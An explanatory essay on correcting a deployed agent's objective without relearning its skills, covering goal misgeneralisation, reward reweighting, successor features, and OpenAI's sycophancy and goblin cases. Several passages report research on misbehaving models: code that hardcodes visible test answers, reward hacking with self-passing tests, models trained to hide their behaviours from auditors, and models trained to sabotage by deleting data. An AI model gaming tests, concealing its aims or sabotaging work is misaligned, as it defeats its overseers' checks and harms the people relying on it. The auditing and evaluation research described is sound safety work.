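# Correcting an agent's objectives after deployment without relearning its competence

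## What it means to change an objective and keep the skills

Correcting a deployed agent's objective means changing what the agent works towards while leaving its skills intact. The problem arises for robots and game-playing programs that learn by trial and error, and also for large language models, which learn first from text. In both cases, the developers have usually spent a great deal on training the system before they find that it skilfully pursues the wrong objective.

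An agent here is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions. For example, a delivery robot that carries parcels from a depot to people's doors might be fast and rarely get lost, but break parcels. At each moment, its cameras and sensors give it a situation *s*, and its policy, the rule that links situations to actions, assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to each available action *a*, such as speeding up, turning, lowering the box or letting go. The policy is a neural network. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusted and that stay fixed while the robot works. Its activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from each new camera image to choose an action. A language model is also an agent, with the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action.

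The robot learned its policy by reinforcement learning. It tried actions, received a numerical reward after each one, and the training procedure shifted the parameters towards actions that led to more reward in total. Designers often build the reward from several measured aspects of behaviour, the reward features, and multiply each by a reward weight that sets how much it counts. For the robot the reward might be

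*r* = *w*₁ × (parcels delivered) − *w*₂ × (minutes taken) − *w*₃ × (parcels broken).

With weights of 10, 1 and 0, a robot that saves two minutes by dropping a box of wine glasses on the step earns two points more than one that bends down to place it there. A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine the features, but it may not capture what people want, as Vamplew, Foale and colleagues point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

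### How skill and objective come apart

An agent's objective is what its behaviour tends to bring about, whether someone wrote it down as a reward or the agent only learned it. Its competence is the skills and knowledge it uses to pursue any objective. A courier robot can use the same balance, map of the town and ability to work a lift whether its objective makes it careful or careless.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lists three reasons a developer might want to change an agent's goal after deployment, and all three could apply to the robot. The designers may have specified the goal badly, as with the robot's zero weight on breakage. Hudson's example is a model that learns to flatter users because developers reward it for replies that users approve of. The developer's preferences may also change, for example if the courier company starts carrying laboratory glass. Or, least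 intuitively, the agent may have learned the wrong goal from a correct specification.

Suppose the designers did penalise breakage, but every parcel in the training depot held foam, so nothing ever broke. A policy that hurries parcels to the door and a policy that hurries them there intact would have earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two goals lead to indistinguishable behaviour during training but different behaviour outside it.

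An agent can keep its capabilities in a new situation but pursue a goal its designers did not intend, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced it in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still cleared the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Similarly, an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner headed for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

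Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from incompetence by comparing two probabilities of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. *p*_agt(τ) is the trajectory's probability if the agent pursues a reward, averaged over many possible rewards, and *p*_dev(τ) is its probability if the agent follows mechanical rules with no goal. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and *p*_agt exceeds *p*_dev on average. In a small gridworld, they estimated a 0.9999 probability that a policy was goal-directed when it walked reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation is intractable in large environments, so for their games the researchers proposed a plausible goal and checked that the behaviour fitted it.

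In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in an agent that nobody had designed to show it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and avoided obstacles as well as before, but its reward fell, even though it could observe the reward. When they instead flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability rather than of goal. The effect can also occur without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the language model Gopher ten worked sums, each of which required querying the user for two unknown quantities. When they then gave it six plus two, which has no unknowns, it still queried the user for the value of six.

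Their definition includes a test of competence, which counts a model as capable of a task if it can learn to perform the task well with little tuning compared with learning it from scratch. The robot should be tested this way before anyone tries to correct its objective. If an afternoon of tuning gets it to set a box down gently, it already has the skill and the objective is at fault. But changing the objective won't stop it from damaging parcels if it can't sense how hard it is gripping. Nor does extra skill correct a wrong goal. An agent that plans with a biased estimate of reward may do more damage once it predicts the world better, because it then plans "more competently towards the wrong goal", in the words of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022).

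It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they built many of their examples to display the effect. Brown and Young (2026) studied it more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, though only in toy mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, most of them on two such goals in succession, and then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. They fitted a single score per object on some of the pairs, and in about 90% of the rest, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. These agents therefore had fairly orderly preferences outside their training, although the training did not require this.

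### Why not train it again

The obvious remedy, repairing the reward or the training data and starting over, is very expensive for the largest models. *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of running estimates from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, roughly a tenth of its spending on computing for research and development. A developer who repeats a known recipe avoids most of the exploratory spending but still has to pay for the final run.

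Training an existing network further takes less computation than training a new one, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a network learns something new. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a network to reproduce supplied answers, with reinforcement learning on the network's own attempts. The tests covered three language tasks and a simulated robot that could already open and close drawers and was learning to pick up a can. At equal performance on the new task, models trained with supervised fine-tuning had lost far more of their earlier abilities than those trained with reinforcement learning, whose scores on old tasks barely changed. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found a similar difference inside one small language model, where supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of the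 existing circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task together.

The danger of forgetting is easy to overstate. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost 30 combinations of model and training method that developers use in practice. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses in knowledge of culture. How much a model forgets seems to depend heavily on how it is trained.

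Even successful retraining brings new errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", questions that the old version of a model answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. These occur even when the average score rises. A retrained robot might break fewer parcels but fail at a garden gate that the old one managed every day. The old objective may also outlast the training meant to replace it. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents that had gone through a second stage with a new goal still favoured colours and shapes from the first stage.

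### Five places to intervene

The alternatives to full retraining differ in which part of the agent they change.

- Re-estimating reward weights changes how much each reward feature counts, so that a broken parcel costs the robot more than the minutes it saves.
- Policy composition changes the mix of existing policies that governs behaviour, for instance by letting a policy that once learned to carry eggs take over near the doorstep.
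- Steering adds a direction, the steering vector, to the network's activations while it runs, and leaves the parameters alone.
- Model editing makes a small, computed change to the parameters themselves, with the aim of altering one specific response.
- Targeted fine-tuning also changes parameters, but through brief further training on examples of the error, such as recordings of bad drops alongside good ones.

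All five depend on the agent storing or computing its objective separately enough from its skills that someone can change the objective without changing the skills. Some agents are designed this way. Vamplew and colleagues describe agents that keep a set of policies, each best for a different trade-off between rewards, so that an operator can select a new trade-off at run time where an agent with a single reward would need retraining. Some planners similarly keep their model of the world separate from their estimate of reward. Training a single network end to end doesn't guarantee a usable separation, so whether such a network has one must be tested.

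In their work on goal misgeneralisation, Shah and colleagues define a goal purely by behaviour, so a network can meet their definition without representing a goal internally. An old test from animal psychology is more useful here because it separates goals from habits. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes the test for a rat that has learned to find water in a maze. The experimenter moves the water. If the rat soon stops running to the old place, it had a goal that could combine with new knowledge, but if it keeps running there, it has only a habit. If the robot's hard landings are a habit in this sense, changing its goal may not affect them.

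There is direct evidence that some robot models separate choosing a goal from carrying out the movements to reach it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of these models join a vision-language network to an "action expert" that generates the motion. In four of the five, an edit on the vision-language side made the model choose the right goal again without any instruction, while comparable random edits did not. The fifth model, which did not respond to the edit, has no separate vision-language pathway.

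In a test on a physical arm, the researchers recorded activations during one task, moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and then replayed the activations into the action expert. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. The activations encoded a route to fixed coordinates, so a correction that transplants them would transfer that route along with the task. The physical test covers one model and one pair of tasks, and the comparison across models comes from simulation.

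Other results are evidence against a clean separation between objectives and skills. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward, and the two had learned different goals. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. An engineer who looked for the agent's objective in the critic would have found one that did not govern the moves.

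*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that networks do not directly encode goals, because many different parameter settings can serve the same goal. In its experiment, up to 1,000 small networks each learned one of two tasks, and a classifier given only their raw parameters could not predict which task a network had learned. This result is an obstacle to reading an objective off the parameters, but it is weaker evidence about correction, because an engineer works on one particular network and can watch its activations as it behaves well and badly.

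### Three tests of a correction

If objectives can be more or less separable from competence, each correction needs to be measured in three ways. Efficacy is how much the correction changes the behaviour it was meant to change. Locality is how much all other behaviour stays the same. Retention is how much of its competence the agent keeps. A side effect is any change in behaviour that the correction was not meant to cause.

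Research on model editing has quantified these ideas, mostly for factual answers. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) defines efficacy as the share of edited prompts for which the model's top answer is the new one, and "specificity", which corresponds to locality, as the share of unrelated prompts for which the top answer is unchanged. *SCAN* (2026) also tests reworded versions of the edited prompt, because a correction that works for only one phrasing is of little use, and separately tests general ability, which corresponds to retention.

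Average scores can hide what a model has forgotten. A model that forgets ten answers out of a hundred and gains ten others has the same score as before. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare results item by item and count an item as forgotten only if the model got it right before and wrong after. They also subtract the forgetting that guessing would produce, because two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random will show 25% "forgetting" between them.

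A correction can pass one of the three tests and fail another. If the corrected robot stops breaking parcels because it no longer leaves the depot, the correction has perfect efficacy but is worthless. If the robot now handles boxes of books as slowly as boxes of glass, it has lost no skill, but the correction has spread beyond its scope. Someone has to decide where that scope ends, because the company may have wanted the robot to walk more slowly with glassware.

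None of these measurements shows whether the agent will allow the next correction. That depends on its corrigibility, which is its disposition not to resist or manipulate authorised people who try to change its objective or shut it down.

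## Finding out what is wrong with the objective

Engineers can't tell what to change from a complaint that the courier robot breaks parcels, because any of four faults could be the cause. The reward may penalize breakage too little, or it may not measure breakage at all. The robot may have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied careful delivery in training. Or it may be handling glass in a way that is right for books. Each fault requires a different correction and a different test to detect it.

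### Four faults and how to tell them apart

If the reward weights are wrong, the agent responds to everything that matters but trades one thing against another at the wrong rate. Suppose the robot loses one point for each minute it takes and two for each parcel it breaks. It will bend down to place a box of glasses if this takes less than two extra minutes, and drop the box if it takes longer. Engineers can find this rate by varying how long careful handling takes and noting when the robot starts dropping the box. If it does switch, but too early or too late, the weights are probably wrong, and engineers can infer better ones from people's feedback.

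Adding something new to the reward can also make its weights wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early assessment, attributes this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, the new signal weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

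Changing the weights can't help if the reward has no feature for the thing that went wrong. Suppose the robot delivers two parcels on time and intact, but leaves one of them across a wheelchair ramp. The reward is a weighted sum *w* · φ(τ), where *w* lists the weights and φ(τ) the feature totals for a trajectory τ. If no feature registers a blocked ramp, the two deliveries have the same φ and get the same reward whatever *w* is. Engineers can therefore detect a missing feature by looking for pairs of outcomes that have equal features but that people consistently judge differently. The robot would be just as indifferent to the ramp if the reward had a feature for it with a weight of zero, so engineers also need to check whether the feature exists.

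Tests can also leave out a consideration. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. If experienced testers are uneasy about a model that scores well, the tests may be missing something.

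An agent that has learned a stand-in for the goal can look perfect until the two require different behavior, as they did in CoinRun when the coin was no longer at the end of the level. Engineers have to create such situations deliberately. For a programming model, the goal might be code that works, and the stand-in might be code that passes the tests the model can see. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on examples of code that passes only the visible tests, then gave them new programming problems. One problem asked for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, and showed a test in which removing "l" from "hello" gives "heo". A model wrote code that returned "heo" for that test and otherwise returned the string unchanged, so it passed the visible test and failed the hidden ones. Code with an honest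 mistake can also fail a hidden test, so it helps to read some of the failures as well as count them.

The remaining fault is behaviour that somebody wanted, but only in certain circumstances. A robot that has learned to creep along icy pavements might also creep along dry ones. The way to detect this is to measure the behaviour inside and outside its proper context. Zhao and colleagues did so for language models by changing the system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before the user's messages. They define the narrowness of a behaviour as

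Δ = *B*(training prompt) − average *B*(other prompts),

where *B* is how often the behaviour appears. After they trained the small model Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others, so Δ was only 16.6 percentage points. A low Δ shows that a behaviour has spread only if *B* is high, since a model that never learned the behaviour would also score near zero.

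The same researchers could partly predict the spread before training by comparing the model's activations under each training prompt with its activations under no system prompt. Across 120 trained models, behaviour stayed narrower when the two sets of activations differed more, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison ranks prompts by risk, but it doesn't forecast how far a particular behaviour will spread.

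### How OpenAI traced its models' goblins

The researchers chose goblins because of a real case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with small creatures, and how its staff found the cause. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit hadn't shown up as a drop in any evaluation score, and it didn't seem alarming at the time.

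The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the models had simply picked up an internet fashion, OpenAI would have expected a more even spread.

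OpenAI then checked the rewards by using Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, with creature words serving as a stand-in for playfulness. That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was, but reinforcement learning can amplify a small advantage if it is consistent.

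This explained the goblins in Nerdy responses but not the third of mentions that came from elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose together in both cases and by nearly the same proportion, although the training applied the reward only with the prompt. The habit could still be much rarer without the prompt, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% is proportionally the same as a rise from 10% to 20%. OpenAI concluded that the style had transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. It reports no comparison run without the reward, so the conclusion rests mainly on the two rates rising together.

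OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could have spread the habit. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a model that has learned to mention goblins will produce examples that mention them. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 turned up many such examples.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reuse may matter a lot. When they trained a small model to mention goblins under the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt alone, the habit stayed largely confined to that prompt, with a Δ of 61.9 points. In a related experiment, they trained the model on goblins with no system prompt before training it under one of three other prompts. Adding the first stage cut the average Δ from 63.5 points to 4.8. The comparison with OpenAI's case is loose because Zhao and colleagues used supervised examples and OpenAI used rewards, but the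 results are consistent with the habit spreading beyond its original context partly because goblins had entered the general training data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often once Nerdy was gone, but retiring a prompt doesn't change what a model has already learned. Filtering the data required some judgement, because raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Changes to rewards and data only help models that have yet to train on them, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality, so OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt in Codex.

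### Telling the model to stop

A prompt instruction is the easiest correction available for a language model. Adding a sentence to the text the model responds to can change its behaviour without changing its parameters. For example, Willison (2026) quotes an instruction OpenAI wrote for Codex that bans mention of goblins, gremlins, four other named creatures, and animals in general unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". A prompt change can also take effect at once. During the sycophancy episode, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

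However, the instruction leaves the learned tendency in place. OpenAI published a command that removes the lines about goblins from Codex's instructions, for users who want it to mention goblins again. Undoing this correction is harmless, but anyone who controls the prompt can undo a more important one just as easily.

Instructions may also fail to override what a model learned in training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and without a system prompt it then accepted 100% of them. A prompt telling it to refuse them lowered the rate to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. They also used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and that function ran without an error. Afterwards, 49.8% of the model's responses under the training prompt contained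 a wrong solution with a self-passing test. Under a prompt that told it not to engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting such flaws, the rate was 53.6%. Repeated training runs differed by more than that gap, so the instruction had no visible benefit.

The difference may be because the first prompt spelled out which reply to give, while the second prohibited a general kind of misconduct without describing the exploit. The researchers did not test this, and the two tasks differ in other ways. If it is right, goblins are about as easy to target with a prompt as anything could be, because the instruction can list the words and anyone can count them afterwards.

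A prompt can also help diagnose the problem. If a model behaves well when told to, it has the skill, and the problem is what it does by default. If it still behaves badly, either it lacks the skill or its default tendency is too strong for an instruction to override, and the engineers need another test to find out which.

### Looking for an objective that nobody has reported

OpenAI's staff could count a particular word, and users had complained about it. An auditor who examines a model before release may have neither clue. To test how well such audits work, researchers train a known objective into a model and ask someone else to find it.

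In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions or hardcoding the answers to software tests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor, questioning each model and then submitting ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. That tool used a helper model to write many opening passages, which the audited model then continued as plain text, outside the chat format.

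Success depended heavily on how the target had been trained. The auditor did best with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession, succeeding 51.3% of the time on average across tools. With models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. These rates overstate the auditor's practical success, because an auditor with one right guess and nine wrong ones still has to find out which one is right.

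Access to the network's internals was of limited help. Tools that read or altered activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but did slightly worse than chat on models with the stronger training against confession. Sometimes the tools found relevant evidence but the auditor missed its meaning. For a model that hardcoded test answers, one tool picked out internal features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering the models towards honesty cut success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

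A human auditor did better in a smaller test at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the conversations, and classified all five models correctly.

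On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but its averages and overall summaries obscured them because even the benign models behaved erratically at times. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This was a fairly easy test, since the saboteurs had no training in concealment and also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. Still, the result is a good reason to read the worst cases as well as the average, whether the agent is a courier robot or a language model.

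### What each correction requires

Once engineers know the fault, their choice of correction also depends on which parts of the agent they can change. A company that rents a language model over the internet may control only the prompt, while the developer can change everything, including the training data.

| Correction | What engineers must be able to read or change | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
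| Prompt instruction | The text that precedes the user's messages | A model that follows written instructions |
| Re-estimating reward weights | The reward features | Feedback from people, and a planner, stored policies or further training to turn the new weights into behaviour |
| Policy composition in reinforcement-learning agents | Stored policies, usually with a forecast of the reward features each will collect | Policies that already cover the skills the new objective calls for |
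| Policy composition in language models | The probability each model gives to every possible next token | Models that divide text into the same tokens |
| Steering | Activations, while the network runs | Examples with and without the behaviour |
| Model editing | Parameters | The specific response to change, and other prompts to check for side effects |
| Targeted fine-tuning | Parameters, or a service that trains them for the customer | Examples of the error and of the behaviour wanted instead |
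| Repair at the source | Training data and reward signals | A new training run, or a model that has yet to reach the affected stage |

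## Re-estimating how much each consideration counts

Suppose the courier robot already registers broken parcels, but its reward penalises them too little. Correcting the reward means changing a single number, and the robot can keep everything it knows about carrying parcels. Changing its behaviour to match is harder. A typical reinforcement-learning agent forecasts only its total reward, which combines deliveries and breakages at the old rates, so it has to relearn its forecasts when the rates change. An agent that forecasts deliveries and breakages separately can apply the new rates to its existing forecasts immediately.

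### Forecasting each feature separately

If φ lists the reward features for a single step, the reward for that step is *r* = φ · *w*, again a weighted sum with the weights in *w*. An agent also cares about later steps, usually with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then follows policy π, its expected discounted total is

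*Q*^π(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …],

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen and the subscripts number the steps. Every reward in the sum uses the same weights, so they can come outside the brackets:

*Q*^π(*s*, *a*) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · *w* = ψ^π(*s*, *a*) · *w*.

The list ψ holds the successor features, which are the expected discounted totals of each reward feature. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced them to move an agent from one objective to another. An agent can learn ψ with the same algorithms that learn expected reward, because both follow the same recursion. The current forecast of ψ equals this step's features plus γ times the forecast at the next step.

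An agent that stores ψ for every policy in its library can re-evaluate each policy under new weights with one multiplication and no new experience. Its estimates of ψ will contain errors, but *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026) proves an error bound that covers all weights up to a given total size at once, so it holds even for weights chosen after seeing the data. In the paper's example, a company fixes a rule for restocking its inventory, records one run of data, and can then change its cost weights without collecting more data.

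Suppose the robot's library holds a fast policy, trained to maximise deliveries, and a careful one, trained to minimise breakages. On a typical route, the fast policy delivers 10 parcels and breaks 4, and the careful one delivers 7 and breaks 1. If we ignore the discount, these counts are the policies' successor features at the depot. With weights of 1 for deliveries and −0.5 for breakages, the fast policy scores 10 − 2 = 8 and the careful one scores 7 − 0.5 = 6.5, so the robot follows the fast policy.

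An operator who has seen the broken glass thinks the fast route deserves a score of 2 and the careful route a score of 5. This gives two equations:

10*w*₁ + 4*w*₂ = 2
7*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 5

Subtracting four times the lower equation from the upper one gives −18*w*₁ = −18, so *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −2. A broken parcel now cancels out two deliveries instead of half of one, and the robot switches to the careful policy.

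### Doing better than any stored policy

The robot can switch policies partway through the route. Suppose the route has two independent legs, an easy one and then a street with steep steps. On the easy leg, the fast policy delivers 5 parcels and the careful policy delivers 3, and neither breaks any. On the steps, the fast policy delivers 5 and breaks 4, while the careful policy delivers 4 and breaks 1. If each leg is treated as one action, the robot can forecast the result of taking the first leg fast or carefully and then following either policy on the second.

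| First leg | Policy for the rest | Deliveries | Breakages | Score with *w* = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Fast | Careful | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Careful | Fast | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Careful | Careful | 7 | 1 | 5 |

The policy with the best forecast starts fast, so the robot hurries along the easy leg. At the steps, it compares the forecasts again. Going fast there would score 5 − 8 = −3 and going carefully would score 4 − 2 = 2, so it slows down. It finishes with 7 points, more than either stored policy scores alone.

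Barreto and colleagues call this procedure generalised policy improvement. With ψᵢ for the successor features of stored policy *i*, the rule is to take the action

argmax over *a* of [ max over *i* of ψᵢ(*s*, *a*) · *w* ].

The rule selects a single action and does not average the policies' action probabilities. It searches over combinations of the next action and the policy to follow afterwards. If a robot at the depot only picked the best whole policy, it would go carefully throughout and score 5.

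The robot went wrong partly because it chose between whole policies. The mixed route scores 8.5 even with the old weights, so the robot would have found it by using the improvement rule, without any correction. The careful policy's forecasts alone would have been enough, because they include the case of one fast leg followed by careful driving. The fast policy's forecasts would matter if speed helped only when the robot kept it up over several actions, since one fast action followed by careful ones would then appear to bring no benefit.

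The result is never worse than any stored policy, as long as the forecasts are exact. To see why, suppose the robot uses the rule for one decision and then switches to whichever stored policy looks best. It does at least as well as under any stored policy *i*, because the rule could have picked that policy's own action. In symbols, if *Q*_max is the highest value that any stored policy gives an action, then on average

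*r* + γ max over *b* of *Q*_max(*s*′, *b*) ≥ *r* + γ*Q*ᵢ(*s*′, πᵢ(*s*′)) = *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*),

where *s*′ is the next situation and *b* ranges over the actions available there. If the robot uses the rule for two decisions before switching, the same argument applies to the extra decision, and so on for three or more. The discount makes whatever happens after the switch matter less and less, so a robot that never switches is no worse off either. The argument assumes that the rest of the world carries on as before, so it can fail for a team of agents that all change their behaviour at once.

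If the value forecasts are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 40ε when γ is 0.95. Overestimates do the most harm because the rule selects the highest forecast, so it tends to act on them.

Never being worse than the library is little comfort if everything in the library is bad. Barreto and colleagues therefore also limit how far the new policy can fall short of the best possible one. If each stored policy *j* is optimal for its own weights *w*ⱼ, the shortfall is at most

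2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min over *j* of ‖*w* − *w*ⱼ‖ + ε),

where φ_max is the largest size the feature list can have in one step and ‖*w* − *w*ⱼ‖ is the distance between the new weights and those behind policy *j*. An agent should therefore do well on an objective close to one it has already trained for.

This bound is weak for distant objectives. The fast policy is optimal for weights of (1, 0) and the careful one for (0, −1), and the closer of these is about 1.4 from the new weights of (1, −2). If the robot delivers or breaks at most one parcel per step, then φ_max is 1, and with γ at 0.95 and exact forecasts the bound on the shortfall is about 57 points. All possible scores lie between −40 and 20, a range of 60, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The actual loss can be far smaller. On the two-leg route, for example, the rule found the best of the four combinations.

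### What happened when researchers changed the objective

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room and could pick up 12 objects of three kinds on the way. Every 20,000 steps, they drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each kind, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. The agent got a signal that the task had changed but had to infer the new weights from its rewards.

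Over 250 tasks, the agent with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an agent that reused old policies by a different method. That second agent earned about twice as much as one that learned every task from scratch. But the agent with successor features also trained a new policy in each task, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from re-evaluating old policies.

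The same researchers also trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach 4 of 12 targets. As it practised, it also got better at reaching the other eight, although it had no policies for them. This result depended on the designers anticipating the arm's later objectives by including the distances to all 12 targets in the reward features.

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in a 10-by-10 grid, moving the goal to a different corner every 100 episodes. An agent with successor features averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for a similar agent that predicted reward directly. But after each move, the researchers also made both agents act almost at random, then gradually reduced the randomness. When they instead kept 30% of actions random and moved the goal every 400 episodes,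 the agent with successor features learned only the first goal. It then hit the limit of 200 steps per episode whenever the goal was somewhere very different.

The agent failed because successor features describe what will happen under one policy. The fast policy's forecast at the depot includes four breakages because that policy will later rush the steps. If the best policy under the new weights takes the steps slowly, the forecast at the depot has to change, although nothing about the depot has changed. Lehnert and colleagues give a similar example with two actions, in which changing the best action in one situation alters the correct forecast in an earlier one.

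The agent in that experiment kept a single set of successor features and overwrote it, so the result isn't evidence against the improvement rule, which keeps each old policy together with its own forecasts. But it does show a limit of changing only the weights, which gives the correct value of every old policy but doesn't produce the policy that would be best under the new weights. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as one of the two main limitations of successor features. The other is that someone has to choose the features in advance.

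### Which policies a library needs

The robot can do well under new weights only if its library contains the right policies, or ones that the rule can combine into them. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning had already been working on this problem. They train agents on several rewards without fixing how much each one counts. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) proved in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* that building such a library is equivalent to the multi-objective problem. If each reward feature is treated as a separate objective, the vector of the agent's expected totals for the objectives is exactly ψ.

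A complete library in this sense is a convex coverage set, which contains at least one optimal policy for every possible *w*. Alegre and his co-authors proved that, with such a library, the improvement rule is also optimal for every *w*. Their proof assumes that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, a condition the robot can meet. Its designers can use the negative of the number of breakages as a feature, which changes the weights from (1, −2) to (1, 2), and then divide by 3 to get (⅓, ⅔). Neither step changes the ranking of policies.

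The library grows one policy at a time. The most useful weights to train on next are always at a "corner", a point where the best stored policy changes, because the largest gap between the library and the optimum must lie at one of these points. The robot's fast and careful policies tie at 6 points each when a breakage subtracts as many points as a delivery adds. A policy trained for those weights would find the mixed route, which scores 8.

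In a game where a submarine trades the value of treasure against the time needed to reach it, the method had to train only three policies. The improvement rule then reproduced every policy in the complete set. With a simulated robot arm and four targets, the method needed five policies, while competing methods trained three times as many and did not quite match it.

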